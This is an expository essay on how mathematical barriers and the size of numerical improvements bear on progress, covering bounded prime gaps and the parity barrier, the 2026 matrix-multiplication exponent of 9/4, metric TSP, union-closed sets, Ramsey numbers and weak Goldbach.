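The GPY method gets around the problem by requiring only that some two of several shifted numbers be prime. It needs fewer shifts when the level of distribution is higher, and the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is that the primes have every level below 1, not just below 1/2. If the conjecture is true, the average number of primes in Maynard's method rises from just under $M_k/4$ to just under $M_k/2$, so $M_k > 2$ is enough to guarantee two primes. Maynard showed that $M_5 > 2$. No admissible tuple of five shifts is narrower than {0, 2, 6, 8, 12}, so the conjecture implies $H_1 \le 12$.

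Four shifts would give 8, but Maynard's weights can't manage it. Polymath8b proved that

$$M_k \le \frac{k}{k-1}\log k,$$

which is about 1.85 for $k = 4$. The proof is short. Write $s = t_1 + \dots + t_k$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the square of the integral of a product by the product of the integrals of the squares, gives

$$\Bigl(\int F\,dt_i\Bigr)^2 \le \int \frac{dt_i}{1-s+kt_i}\;\cdot\int (1-s+kt_i)\,F^2\,dt_i .$$

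The first integral on the right equals $\log k/(k-1)$ whatever the other coordinates are. We integrate both sides over those coordinates and add the inequalities for $i = 1, \dots, k$. The factors $1-s+kt_i$ add up to $k - ks + ks = k$, so $kJ(F)$ is at most $\frac{k}{k-1}\log k$ times $I(F)$.

At $k = 50$ the formula gives 3.992, just under the 4 needed for an unconditional proof. Maynard's original method therefore could not have worked with 50 shifts for any choice of $F$, and Polymath8b needed the epsilon trick to reach the bound of 246.

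The generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture extends the same assumption to a wide class of sequences built by multiplying numbers from two other sequences. Under this assumption, the weight can use larger divisors, and Polymath8b reduced the tuple to the three shifts {0, 2, 6}, which gives $H_1 \le 6$. The number theorist Andrew Granville likewise put the limit of the combined techniques at 12, "or arguably 6", in a comment printed at the front of Kevin Broughan's book *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (2021).

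Polymath8b also explained why sieve methods can't lower the bound below 6. Suppose we tried to prove $H_1 \le 4$ by showing that, for infinitely many $n$, either $n$ and $n+2$ are both prime or $n+2$ and $n+6$ are. Suppose we then kept only those $n$ for which the parity of the number of prime factors of $n+2$ differs from that of both $n$ and $n+6$. About a quarter of all $n$ should remain, and for these neither pair can consist of two primes. The input to the sieve would again look the same, so a sieve proof would lead to a false conclusion.

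But $n$ and $n+6$ now have the same parity, so they can still both be prime. Excluding this pair as well would require three numbers whose parities all differ, and there are only two parities. Selberg's example is therefore no longer an obstacle once there are three shifts, and no admissible triple is narrower than 6.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis gives only the level of 1/2 that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already supplies on average, so it doesn't help here. Going further would require a smaller error for each modulus than the hypothesis guarantees. Number theorists expect an error of around $\sqrt{x/q}$ for the modulus $q$, while the hypothesis gives only about $\sqrt{x}$. Summed over all $q$ up to $x^\theta$, the expected errors total about $x^{(1+\theta)/2}$, which is smaller than $x$ for every $\theta$ below 1. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture covers this range, but even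 a full proof of it would leave the parity barrier in place.

### Ways around the parity barrier

Before Zhang bounded the gap between two primes, Chen Jingrun had kept the gap at 2 and relaxed the requirement that both numbers be prime. Chen's theorem, published in full in 1973, is that there are infinitely many primes $p$ for which $p+2$ has at most two prime factors. Progress here is measured by the permitted number of prime factors, and reaching 1 would prove the twin prime conjecture. In the parallel problem for Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns writing an even number as a prime plus a number with few prime factors, the count fell to 5 and then 4 in the early 1960s, to 3 in 1965 and to 2 with Chen, and it hasn't fallen since.

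Selberg's example doesn't obstruct Chen's theorem, because the theorem allows $p+2$ to have one or two prime factors, so the number of factors can be odd or even. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't determine which of the two occurs, and it would still be true if $p+2$ were a product of exactly two primes in all but finitely many cases.

Chen's proof starts by counting the primes $p$ for which $p+2$ has no small factors, with weights that penalise some of the unwanted ones. It then subtracts the cases where $p+2$ is a product of three primes. To bound their number, Chen ran through products of three primes, subtracted 2, and sieved for primes among the results, rather than starting from the primes and examining $p+2$. A sieve can give this upper bound, though not the corresponding lower bound. The upper bound is too large by a constant factor, but it was small enough for the subtraction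 to leave something positive.

John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec got past the barrier for a different problem. In 1998 they proved that infinitely many primes have the form $x^2 + y^4$, such as $41 = 5^2 + 2^4$ and $97 = 9^2 + 2^4$. Only about $N^{3/4}$ numbers up to $N$ have this form, and such rarity normally makes primes harder to find. Friedlander and Iwaniec gave the sieve an extra kind of input. Roughly speaking, they showed that among members of the set that are products $mn$ of two fairly large factors, the parity of $m$ is unrelated to the parity of $n$. Selberg's even set fails this test because the two parities always agree there.

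The proof uses the fact that $x^2 + y^4$ factors as $(x + iy^2)(x - iy^2)$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the numbers $p+2$. Mathematicians know what sort of fact would be enough to overcome the parity barrier, but they don't know how to prove one for twin primes.

Roger Heath-Brown found a hypothetical source for such a fact in 1983. A real Dirichlet character $\chi$ gives each whole number the value 1, −1 or 0 according to its remainder modulo some fixed number, with $\chi(mn) = \chi(m)\chi(n)$. Modulo 4, for instance, $\chi$ is 1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3 and 0 for even numbers. A Siegel zero is a zero of such a character's L-function at a real number extremely close to 1. If one existed, $\chi(p)$ would be −1 for nearly all primes $p$ over a long range. For most numbers $n$ with no small factors, $\chi(n)$ would then be 1 if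 $n$ had an even number of prime factors and −1 if it had an odd number. The remainder of $n$ would determine this parity, so sieves, which can handle remainders, could detect it. Heath-Brown proved that if there are infinitely many Siegel zeros, the twin prime conjecture is true.

Until 2026, mathematicians knew from Heath-Brown's theorem that either there were only finitely many Siegel zeros or the twin prime conjecture was true. There turned out to be no Siegel zeros. In October 2026, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) counted "a fair number" of new ways to exclude them. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions also excludes them, because it shows that every zero in the relevant region has real part 1/2. Heath-Brown's theorem is still correct, but it can't be used to prove the twin prime conjecture because its assumption, that there are infinitely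 many Siegel zeros, is false. A conditional result can therefore stop being useful when its condition is disproved. If the assumption had been proved instead, the twin prime conjecture would have followed.

Tao proposed a numerical way to compare the new arguments, even though they all exclude Siegel zeros. Gauss knew nine whole numbers $d$, from 1 to 163, for which the number system built from $\sqrt{-d}$ has unique factorisation into primes. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth. Without using Heegner's proof, each argument against Siegel zeros should still give an upper limit on the size of a tenth, and a lower limit would indicate a stronger argument. Dorian Goldfeld's 1976 method gave a limit of $e^{7000}$, which Joseph Oesterlé improved to $e^{55}$. Because mathematicians have known for decades that there is no tenth, the limit measures only the method.

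### The exponent of matrix multiplication

For matrix multiplication, people can now check the barriers against the answer. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two tables of size $n \times n$ by the school method takes $n^3$ multiplications. The exponent $\omega$ is the smallest number for which about $n^\omega$ operations are enough, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The product has $n^2$ entries, so $\omega$ is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

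In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two $2 \times 2$ matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The entries can themselves be matrices, so one can cut a large matrix into four blocks, cut each block into four, and so on. Doubling $n$ then multiplies the work by 7, which gives $\omega \le \log_2 7 \approx 2.807$.

Later records came from less direct constructions. Arnold Schönhage discovered that two unrelated calculations can take far fewer multiplications together than separately. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which one calculation takes 16 multiplications and another takes 9, but the two together take 17, if one allows methods that are exact only in a limit. In 1987 Strassen introduced the laser method, which starts from a calculation that needs few multiplications and is not itself a matrix multiplication.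 The method takes many copies of this calculation and removes terms until only separate matrix multiplications remain, which gave an exponent of 2.479. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd adapted it to a better starting calculation and reached 2.376 in 1990.

For more than thirty years after that, every record came from a finer analysis of Coppersmith and Winograd's building block. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the new record as the end of the line for the method, but further refinements lowered the bound to 2.371177. The total improvement since Coppersmith and Winograd was about 0.0043, just over 1% of the distance from their bound to 2.

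In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained why progress was so slow. They proved that even a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to this building block, cannot give a bound below 2.3078, so no refinement within that framework can prove $\omega = 2$.

Later barriers cover many more techniques, and the idea behind them is simple. Suppose each copy of a building block costs $r$ multiplications, and one can convert it back into at most $r^{1-\delta}$ separate multiplications, both measured per copy over a large number of copies. An $n \times n$ matrix multiplication can be converted into about $n^2$ separate multiplications. If $m$ copies of the building block yield such a matrix multiplication, then

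$$n^2 \le r^{m(1-\delta)}, \qquad\text{so the cost } r^m \text{ is at least } n^{2/(1-\delta)}.$$

A building block that loses something when converted back therefore can't give a bound below $2/(1-\delta)$, whichever conversion method one uses. Li gives a limit of 2.16805 for Coppersmith and Winograd's building blocks.

### What happened to the barriers in 2026

In September and October 2026, OpenAI released three preprints on $\omega$. The first used the laser method to improve the record slightly, the second lowered it to 2.258, and the third lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Li traces the two large steps to one new technique, the untwisting lemma.

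Strassen's building block of 1987 consists of two small matrix multiplications that share a set of variables. Merging them into one larger multiplication would give a bound of 2.322, but the shared variables are labelled by columns in one and by rows in the other. The laser method avoids this conflict by keeping the pieces separate, which is why it gave only 2.479. By the untwisting lemma, the merger is possible if one takes many copies and adds a catalyst, a calculation that is needed along the way but is available again at the end. Here the catalyst is polynomial multiplication. With this change, Strassen's building block gives a better bound than any the laser method has produced.

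The barrier at 2.3078 was correct, but it applied to methods that only remove terms in a fixed arrangement, and the new argument isn't one of them. The catalyst requires little computation because two polynomials can be multiplied by evaluating them at a few points, multiplying the values, and interpolating. The limit of 2.16805 still applies to Coppersmith and Winograd's building blocks, with or without untwisting.

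For the bound of 9/4, OpenAI switched to polynomial multiplication as the building block. Multiplying two polynomials with $a$ coefficients each takes $2a-1$ multiplications, and one can convert the polynomial multiplication back into at least $a$ separate multiplications. As $a$ grows, the loss becomes negligible on a logarithmic scale, and the general barrier falls to 2, where it rules nothing out. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned the proof into an explicit algorithm for integer matrices.

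*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved within three weeks that the new method could not give further improvements. The paper constructed a function that assigns a size to every calculation in the method's argument. An $n \times n$ matrix multiplication has size $n^{9/4}$, and $r$ separate multiplications have size $r$. None of the permitted steps can turn a calculation into a larger one, so any argument built from these steps needs $r \ge n^{9/4}$ multiplications to do the matrix multiplication. The theorem covered only the ingredients of the method's proof, but the paper noted that if the function could be extended to respect all possible conversions, $\omega$ itself would be 9/4.

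On 24 November OpenAI proved that $\omega$, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, so the conjecture that it equals 2 is false. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than a minimum that OpenAI proved separately. The Lean proof covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild passed two proof checkers.

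| Techniques | Best bound on $\omega$ | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laser method with Coppersmith and Winograd's building blocks | 2.371177 | 2.3078 |
| Any conversion of those building blocks, with untwisting | 2.258 | 2.16805 |
| The steps in the proof of 9/4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| All algorithms | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Only the last row is about matrix multiplication itself. Before November, the barriers gave no good reason to doubt that $\omega = 2$, since a weak method will stop short whether or not the conjecture is true. They also gave little indication of how hard a better method would be to find. The limit of 2.3078 stood for eleven years before OpenAI got past it, while the parity barrier has blocked sieve proofs of the twin prime conjecture for about seventy-five years.

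A barrier makes it possible to judge an improvement before anyone has made it. By 2015 it was clear that a slightly better bound from the laser method could not settle whether $\omega$ was 2. Similarly, a bound of 100 or even 10 on $H_1$ would be a new theorem, but if it came from the same kind of sieve, a proof of the twin prime conjecture would still need a fact about primes that distinguishes the two parities.

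## Why does the size of an improvement say so little about progress?

Often nobody knows of a barrier, and then people tend to judge an improvement by its size. A common measure is the gap-closed score, the share of the distance from a baseline to the endpoint that a result covers. For the bound of 186 on prime gaps, the score can be about 1% or 99.9997%, depending on choices that have nothing to do with primes.

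### Scales and baselines

Take Zhang's 70,000,000 as the baseline and 2 as the endpoint. The fall to 246 then closes

$$\frac{70{,}000{,}000-246}{70{,}000{,}000-2}\approx 99.9997\%$$

of the distance. By this measure the twin prime conjecture was all but finished in 2014, and the step from 246 to 186 adds less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

This seems unfair to the later work, since 70,000,000 was a careless number that anyone could have lowered. On a logarithmic scale every halving counts the same, wherever it happens. The fall to 246 then closes

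$$\frac{\log 70{,}000{,}000-\log 246}{\log 70{,}000{,}000-\log 2}\approx 72\%$$

of the distance, and 186 brings this to about 74%.

Neither scale works for Zhang's own theorem. Before 2013 there was no finite bound, so the baseline would be infinite and the share of the distance closed would be meaningless. Using the reciprocal $1/H$ of a bound $H$ avoids this problem. Having no bound then counts as 0, the endpoint is 1/2, and a bound of $H$ closes $2/H$ of the distance. On this scale, Zhang's theorem closes about three millionths of a percent of the distance.

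| Bound on $H_1$ | Linear scale, from 70,000,000 | Logarithmic scale, from 70,000,000 | Reciprocal scale, from no bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.000003% |
| 4,680 | 99.993% | 55% | 0.04% |
| 600 | 99.9991% | 67% | 0.3% |
| 246 | 99.9997% | 72% | 0.8% |
| 186 | 99.9997% | 74% | 1.1% |
| 6 (conditional) | 99.999994% | 94% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Many other scales are possible. A suitable choice of scale can put any result strictly between the baseline and the endpoint at any percentage strictly between 0 and 100. The scales agree only on which of two bounds is better.

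The baseline matters just as much, because a weaker one makes the same theorem look better. On the linear scale, a bound of 186 closes 69% of the distance to 2 when measured from Maynard's 600, but only 25% when measured from 246.

A scale that tracked difficulty would have to give a lot of weight both to Zhang's first finite bound, which Su called the most influential breakthrough in this line of work, and to the stretch from 6 to 2, where the parity barrier lies. The logarithmic scale gives that stretch 6% and can't score Zhang's theorem at all. The reciprocal scale gives the stretch 67% but gives Zhang's theorem almost nothing. Someone could design a scale that gives weight to both, but only by asking number theorists which parts are hard, and then the scale would add nothing to their answer.

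The size of an improvement is also a poor guide to its difficulty in the middle of the range. Su told 韩 that getting from 240 to 188 went fairly smoothly, but the last step, from 188 to 186, took the most work.

### The travelling salesman and $10^{-36}$

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. In the metric version, going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. Nobody expects a fast algorithm that always finds the best tour, so researchers look for fast algorithms whose tour is at most some fixed multiple of the shortest length. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found one whose tour is at most 3/2 times the shortest length.

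Christofides's algorithm begins with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. The tree is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg of a tour leaves a spanning tree. But a tour needs an even number of links at every city, and the tree has an odd number at some of them. The algorithm therefore pairs up these odd cities and links each pair, choosing the pairing with the smallest total length. A trip that visits only the odd cities, in the order of the shortest tour, is no longer than that tour. Every other leg of this trip gives one pairing and the remaining legs give another, so the shortest pairing is at most half as long as the tour. With the new links added, every city has an even number of links, so one can walk along each link exactly once and return to the start. Skipping cities already visited turns the walk into a tour at most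 3/2 as long as the shortest one.

The ratio stayed at 3/2 for more than forty years. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2020), in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, lowered it by a little over $10^{-36}$. For a tour as long as the diameter of the observable universe, this improves the guarantee by about a nanometre.

Their algorithm uses a random tree instead of the shortest one. It first computes the shortest fractional tour, which gives each link between cities a share between 0 and 1. The shares of the links at each city must add up to 2, and the shares of the links leaving any group of cities must add up to at least 2. Real tours also meet these conditions, so the shortest fractional tour is no longer than the best real one. The algorithm then draws a spanning tree that is as random as possible, given that each link must appear with a probability nearly equal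 to its share. On average, this tree is also no longer than the best tour.

The saving comes from the pairing. If a group contains an odd number of odd cities, the pairing must link it to the outside, so the shares leaving the group must add up to at least 1. Halving every share of the fractional tour always meets this requirement, at half the length of a tour, which is Christofides's bound again. But if the random tree crosses the boundary of a group an even number of times, the group contains an even number of odd cities and needs no outside link. The proof shows that this happens often enough, in groups whose halved shares add up to only 1, to lower some of the shares further. The expected length of the pairing then falls just below half that of the best tour.

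The tiny constant seems to come from the analysis, which relies on very cautious probability estimates, so the algorithm may do much better than the proof guarantees. Many researchers expect that a ratio of 4/3 is possible. The new ratio closes about $6 \times 10^{-36}$ of the gap to 4/3, so progress measured this way would be zero after any sensible rounding.

The idea has nevertheless been useful elsewhere. In *A (Slightly) Improved Bound on the Integrality Gap of the Subtour LP* (2021), the same three researchers proved that the best real tour is always less than 3/2 times as long as the best fractional one. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (2026) deals with a harder problem, in which the route must include certain streets. Greg Frederickson had adapted Christofides's method to this problem long before, and surveys still listed its ratio as 3/2 even after the ratio for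 the traveling salesman problem had fallen.

In November 2026, *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time* got the ratio below 2 for algorithms that are too fast to read all the distances. A ratio of 2 was already possible by estimating the length of the shortest spanning tree, since walking along each of its links twice visits every city. For ordinary fast algorithms, the ratio has improved again since 2020, but it still seems to be only minutely below 3/2.

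### Union-closed sets and the first constant

Gilmer's bound of 1% for union-closed collections closes 2% of the distance from 0 to the conjectured 50%. It was also weaker than the previous bound for every collection small enough to write down. Gilmer (2022) recounts in *A constant lower bound for the union-closed sets conjecture* that Emanuel Knill and Piotr Wójcik had already proved that some element belongs to a share of the sets comparable to $1/\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of sets. Ignoring a constant factor, this share is 5% for a million sets, and it falls below 1% only when $N$ exceeds $2^{100}$.

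But $1/\log_2 N$ tends to zero as the collections grow, so the older theorem left open whether every element could be rare in a large collection. Gilmer's theorem ruled this out. The survey *Entropy methods in combinatorics* (2026) says that relatively little progress had been made on the conjecture before Gilmer's theorem, though it had inspired more than fifty papers.

Gilmer had already noted that his method could not go beyond 0.38197, and within days several groups separately proved that it reaches that limit. The difficulty was that the chance of finding an element in a random set can depend on which other elements the set contains. In *Improved Lower Bound for Frankl's Union-Closed Sets Conjecture* (2022), Alweiss, Huang and Sellke showed that it is enough to check the cases in which this chance takes at most two values, one of which is 1. This reduces the problem to an inequality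 in one variable.

The gap-closed score thus rose from 2% to 76% in less than a week. Later progress was much slower than extrapolating from that week would have predicted. Liu's *Improving the Lower Bound for the Union-closed Sets Conjecture* (2023) raised the bound to 0.382709, which added only about 0.15 percentage points to the score. That record stood until *Beyond Liu's 0.382709 threshold for the union-closed sets conjecture* (2026) passed it with a further refinement.

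Another paper, *The weighted union-set conjecture is false* (2026), disproved a version of the conjecture in which the sets carry weights. The original conjecture was apparently still open in the autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an internal OpenAI model as of 7 October, has 37 groups of results in combinatorics, none with union-closed sets in its title.

### Ramsey numbers and the base 4

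The diagonal Ramsey number $R(k)$ is the smallest $n$ such that, whenever every two of $n$ points are joined by a red or blue line, some $k$ of the points are all joined to each other in one colour. For example, $R(3) = 6$, so among any six people there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Nobody can compute $R(k)$ exactly for large $k$, so mathematicians study how fast it grows.

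Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 that $R(k) \le 4^k$, and a version of the argument fits in a few sentences. We start with $4^k = 2^{2k}$ points and pick one. At least half of its lines have the same colour, so we keep the points at the other end of those lines and discard the rest. We then repeat this with the remaining points. Each round at worst halves the set, so there is room for $2k$ picks. Each picked point is joined to all the later picks in one colour. This colour is the same for at least $k$ of the $2k$ picks, so all the lines between those $k$ points have that colour.

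In 1947 Erdős showed that $R(k)$ is larger than $\sqrt{2}^{\,k}$ by proving that, with so few points, a random colouring has a positive chance of avoiding all such groups. The base of the exponential therefore lies between about 1.414 and 4, if there is a single base. According to the website Erdős Problems, Erdős offered \$100 for a proof that a single base exists and \$1,000 for a proof that it doesn't, adding that the second offer was "really a joke".

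Nobody changed either base for the next three quarters of a century. Andrew Thomason in 1988, David Conlon in 2009 and Ashwin Sah in 2020 did improve the upper bound, as *Ashwin Sah's new diagonal Ramsey number upper bound* (2020) recounts. They divided $4^k$ by larger and larger factors, and the later factors grow faster than any fixed power of $k$. But all of them grow more slowly than an exponential, so the base was still 4, and a chart of the base would show no progress from this work.

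*An exponential improvement for diagonal Ramsey* (Campos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) finally lowered the base, to $4 - 1/128$, or about 3.992. At $k = 1{,}000$ the new expression is only about seven times smaller than $4^k$, a number with 603 digits. The mathematician Yuval Wigderson told Quanta Magazine (2023) that he was "literally shaking for half an hour to an hour" when he heard the news.

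In the 1935 argument, each pick can halve the one set that remains. Campos and colleagues keep two sets of points, $X$ and $Y$. They build a red group joined in red to both sets, and a blue group that only has to be joined in blue to $X$, so adding to the blue group shrinks $X$ but not $Y$. If $X$ runs out before the blue group reaches $k$ points, the red group is joined in red to a set $Y$ that is larger than the old argument would have left. It is then enough to find in $Y$ either $k$ points joined to each other in blue, or enough points joined to each other in red to complete the red group. The hard part is keeping enough of the lines between $X$ and $Y$ red, since otherwise each addition to the red group would shrink $Y$ too much.

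Once people understood the method, lowering the base further became an optimisation problem. Gupta, Ndiaye and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the CGMS upper bound on Ramsey numbers*, replaced the algorithm with a simpler induction and reached 3.7992. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, includes the base as a number to minimise. It asks for a function

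$$F(\lambda) = (1+\lambda)\log(1+\lambda) - \lambda\log\lambda + p(\lambda)e^{-\lambda}$$

that meets certain inequalities, and the base is then $e^{F(1)}$. If the correction $p$ is zero, $F(1)$ equals $\log 4$, which is the bound of 1935. The value 3.7992 corresponds to $p(1) \approx -0.14$.

In September 2026, *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers* lowered the base to 3.69507. The paper also calculates that, from its starting bound, its technique can't get the exponent below 1.305, which corresponds to a base of about 3.688. The technique could therefore lower the previous record by at most 0.111, and the paper has already lowered it by 0.104.

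The work since 2023 has closed about 12% of the gap if the true base is $\sqrt2$, and about 76% if it is 3.6. Nobody knows the true base, so this share would not be defined even if everyone agreed on a scale and a baseline.

### Three kinds of improvement

These cases suggest sorting improvements by what they change. The first bound of its kind gives a guarantee where there was none, as Zhang's did for prime gaps and Gilmer's did for union-closed sets. Its exact value hardly matters, and others usually improve it quickly because the author had no reason to optimize it.

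A natural value is one that a short argument produces exactly, with no parameters left to tune, such as 3/2 for the travelling salesman problem or 4 for Ramsey numbers. When such a value has stood for decades, mathematicians may reasonably wonder whether it is the true value, or at least the best anyone can prove. Any improvement shows that it is neither, and an improvement of $10^{-36}$ shows this as well as one of 0.1 would.

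The third kind is optimisation inside a known method. Here the size of an improvement is somewhat informative if it is measured against the method's own limit. Going from 0.01 to 0.38197 for union-closed sets reached that limit, which was worth knowing, although it gives no information about the remaining gap to 0.5. Size also matters to anyone who wants to use the number itself. For example, a delivery company would gain nothing useful from lowering a ratio from $3/2$ to $3/2 - 10^{-36}$.

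The kind of improvement doesn't predict what will follow, though. The Ramsey base fell by a further 0.3 in the three and a half years after it dropped below 4, but the travelling salesman ratio has barely moved in the six years since it dropped below 3/2. For union-closed sets, 0.38197 was also a natural value, and dependent draws soon narrowly improved on it. But it had stood for only weeks, so passing it was much weaker evidence of a new idea than passing the Ramsey value of 4, which dated from 1935.

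The prime gap record is a harder test because its numbers all look like the same kind of result. The main bounds start at Zhang's 70,000,000 and fall to 4,680, 600, 246, 240, 212 and 186. They are listed here by size, as a reader of the numbers alone would see them, although the proof of 186 didn't build on 212. On a logarithmic scale, the six steps close about 55%, 12%, 5%, 0.1%, 0.7% and 0.8% of the distance from 70,000,000 to 2.

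The step to 4,680 is by far the largest, and it was an optimisation. Maynard's step to 600 is harder to classify from $H_1$ alone, because it wasn't the first finite bound and 4,680 was neither a natural value nor a long-standing record. But his proof passed a natural value that $H_1$ doesn't show, the ratio of 4 that the older weights could approach but never reach. It also gave the first finite bounds for groups of three or more primes.

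The step to 246 was mostly optimisation, but the same project also went below a natural value for larger groups of primes, which the number 246 does not reflect. Finding $m+1$ primes close together with Maynard's weights requires a tuple whose length grows like $e^{2m/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the level of distribution. The classical level of 1/2 gives $e^{4m}$. Stadlmann notes that the Polymath project lowered the 4 to $4 - 28/157$, or about 3.82, using the higher level from its first phase.

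theHigherGeometer explained the small size of Stadlmann's own step, to 240, by saying that the technique was the novelty, and that rumours of a competing result may have left little time to push the number down. The number 246 had stood for twelve years, but it was only the place where an optimisation had stalled, so 240 doesn't count as passing a natural value. It is better to count it as the start of a new method, whose first number is as incidental as Zhang's was. MathWorld lists another proof of 240, dated two days later and attributed to the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Su had passed through the same number on the way to 186. A bound of 240 could therefore be a new method, or a stop on the way to something else.

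The step to 186 came partly from optimisation and partly from a new way of choosing divisors. Su told 韩 that it was not a major breakthrough mathematically, which seems right for twin primes. A better test of the new method is whether other people can use it on problems it wasn't designed for, as happened with the random trees of Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan. Kapila's October paper, which Lewulis cites, gives new bounds for groups of three to six primes, which is some early evidence that they can.

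## When did better numbers lead all the way to a proof?

The weak Goldbach conjecture is that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It would follow from Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers, because one can subtract 3 from an odd number and write the rest as a sum of two primes. In 1937, Ivan Vinogradov proved the weak conjecture for all odd numbers above some threshold. One way to finish the proof was then to lower the threshold until computers could check every smaller case, and Harald Helfgott did this in 2013.

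### Weak Goldbach

Both proofs use the circle method. In a slightly simplified form, take an odd number $n$ and define

$$S(\alpha)=\sum_{p\le n}(\log p)\,e^{2\pi i\alpha p},$$

where $p$ runs over the primes up to $n$. Each term is an arrow in the plane, turned through an angle that depends on $\alpha$ and $p$. If we multiply three copies together and average over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the arrows cancel except for triples of primes that add up to $n$:

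$$\int_0^1 S(\alpha)^3e^{-2\pi i\alpha n}\,d\alpha=\sum_{p_1+p_2+p_3=n}(\log p_1)(\log p_2)(\log p_3).$$

If this is positive, $n$ is a sum of three primes.

$S(\alpha)$ is large when $\alpha$ is close to a fraction with a small denominator. At $\alpha=1/2$, for instance, the arrows of all the odd primes point the same way. Number theorists call the short intervals around these fractions the major arcs. They can estimate $S$ accurately there, and the integral over these arcs is comparable to $n^2$. Everywhere else, on the minor arcs, they can only prove that $|S|$ is fairly small. The minor arcs contribute at most

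$$\max|S|\cdot\int_0^1|S(\alpha)|^2\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\max|S|\cdot n\log n,$$

where the maximum is over the minor arcs. It is therefore enough to keep $|S|$ below a small multiple of $n/\log n$ there, and Vinogradov proved that this is true for all large $n$.

With two primes instead of three, $S$ appears only squared, so there is no third factor to make small. This bound on the minor arcs is then about $n\log n$, while the major arcs contribute a term comparable to $n$. As Helfgott (2015) explains in *The ternary Goldbach problem*, better upper bounds on $|S|$ would not fix this, so the method doesn't prove the conjecture for even numbers.

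The threshold is the point where the main term overtakes the error, and it can be enormous because logarithms grow slowly. If the main term were $n^2$ and the error were $100n^2/\log n$, the main term would exceed the error only when $n$ is above $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. Halving the constant to 50 would lower the threshold to about $5\times10^{21}$.

Vinogradov's first proof gave no value for the threshold at all, since it couldn't rule out Siegel zeros. Later versions did give one, and these are the values that Helfgott lists:

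| Year | Author | Threshold | Number of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Borozdkin | $e^{e^{e^{41.96}}}$ | itself a number with about $7\times10^{17}$ digits |
| 1956 | Borozdkin | $e^{e^{16.038}}$ | about 4 million |
| 1989 | Chen and Wang | $e^{e^{11.503}}$ | about 43,000 |
| 1996 | Chen and Wang | $e^{e^{9.715}}$ | about 7,200 |
| 2002 | Liu and Wang | $2\times10^{1346}$ | 1,347 |
| May 2013 | Helfgott | $10^{29}$ | 30 |
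| December 2013 | Helfgott | $10^{27}$ | 28 |

Every threshold known before 2013 was too large for a computer to check all the cases below it. Even a clever check up to $C$ takes well over $\sqrt C$ steps, which is about $10^{673}$ for the 2002 value. The universe contains around $10^{80}$ protons and is less than $10^{30}$ picoseconds old, so a computer that used every proton to take one step per picosecond would have completed only about $10^{110}$ steps by now.

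Helfgott thought that fine-tuning the earlier proofs could not close the remaining gap either, so he went back to Vinogradov's outline and rebuilt the estimates. On the major arcs, the size of $S$ depends on the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions. The generalised Riemann hypothesis would have located all of them, but it was still unproved in 2013. David Platt instead checked the zeros by computer for every modulus $q$ up to 300,000, to a height of at least $10^8/q$. Helfgott then gave the primes smooth weights, chosen so that the unchecked zeros higher up would have almost no effect.

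A finite check covers only finitely many moduli, so the major arcs had to be few and narrow, which left more of the range to the minor arcs. Helfgott therefore needed sharper bounds on $|S|$ on the minor arcs and a better estimate of how much of the integral of $|S|^2$ falls on them. He obtained the estimate using the large sieve, a general inequality that limits how unevenly a set of numbers can spread over remainders.

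The computer check was finished before the threshold was low enough for it to complete the proof. In *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, Helfgott and Platt (2013) again subtracted a prime to reach an even number that computers had already checked. They built a sequence of primes up to about $8.875\times10^{30}$ with no gap longer than the checked range, which requires at least two trillion primes. Helfgott's threshold of $10^{29}$ was almost 90 times smaller than the top of this sequence, which completed the proof. The preprint *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) lowered the threshold further, so that a home computer could do the check over a weekend, given the earlier results for even numbers.

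Mathematicians had also been working toward the same result by lowering a different number. Lev Schnirelmann proved in 1933 that every whole number above 1 is a sum of at most $K$ primes, for some unspecified $K$. $K$ was down to 6,000,000,000 by 1969 and 19 by 1983. Olivier Ramaré reached 6 for even numbers in 1995, and Tao reached 5 for odd numbers in 2012. The 2013 proof came from Vinogradov's approach rather than from lowering Tao's 5 to 3. The two approaches shared some technique, since Tao also relied on a finite check of zeros.

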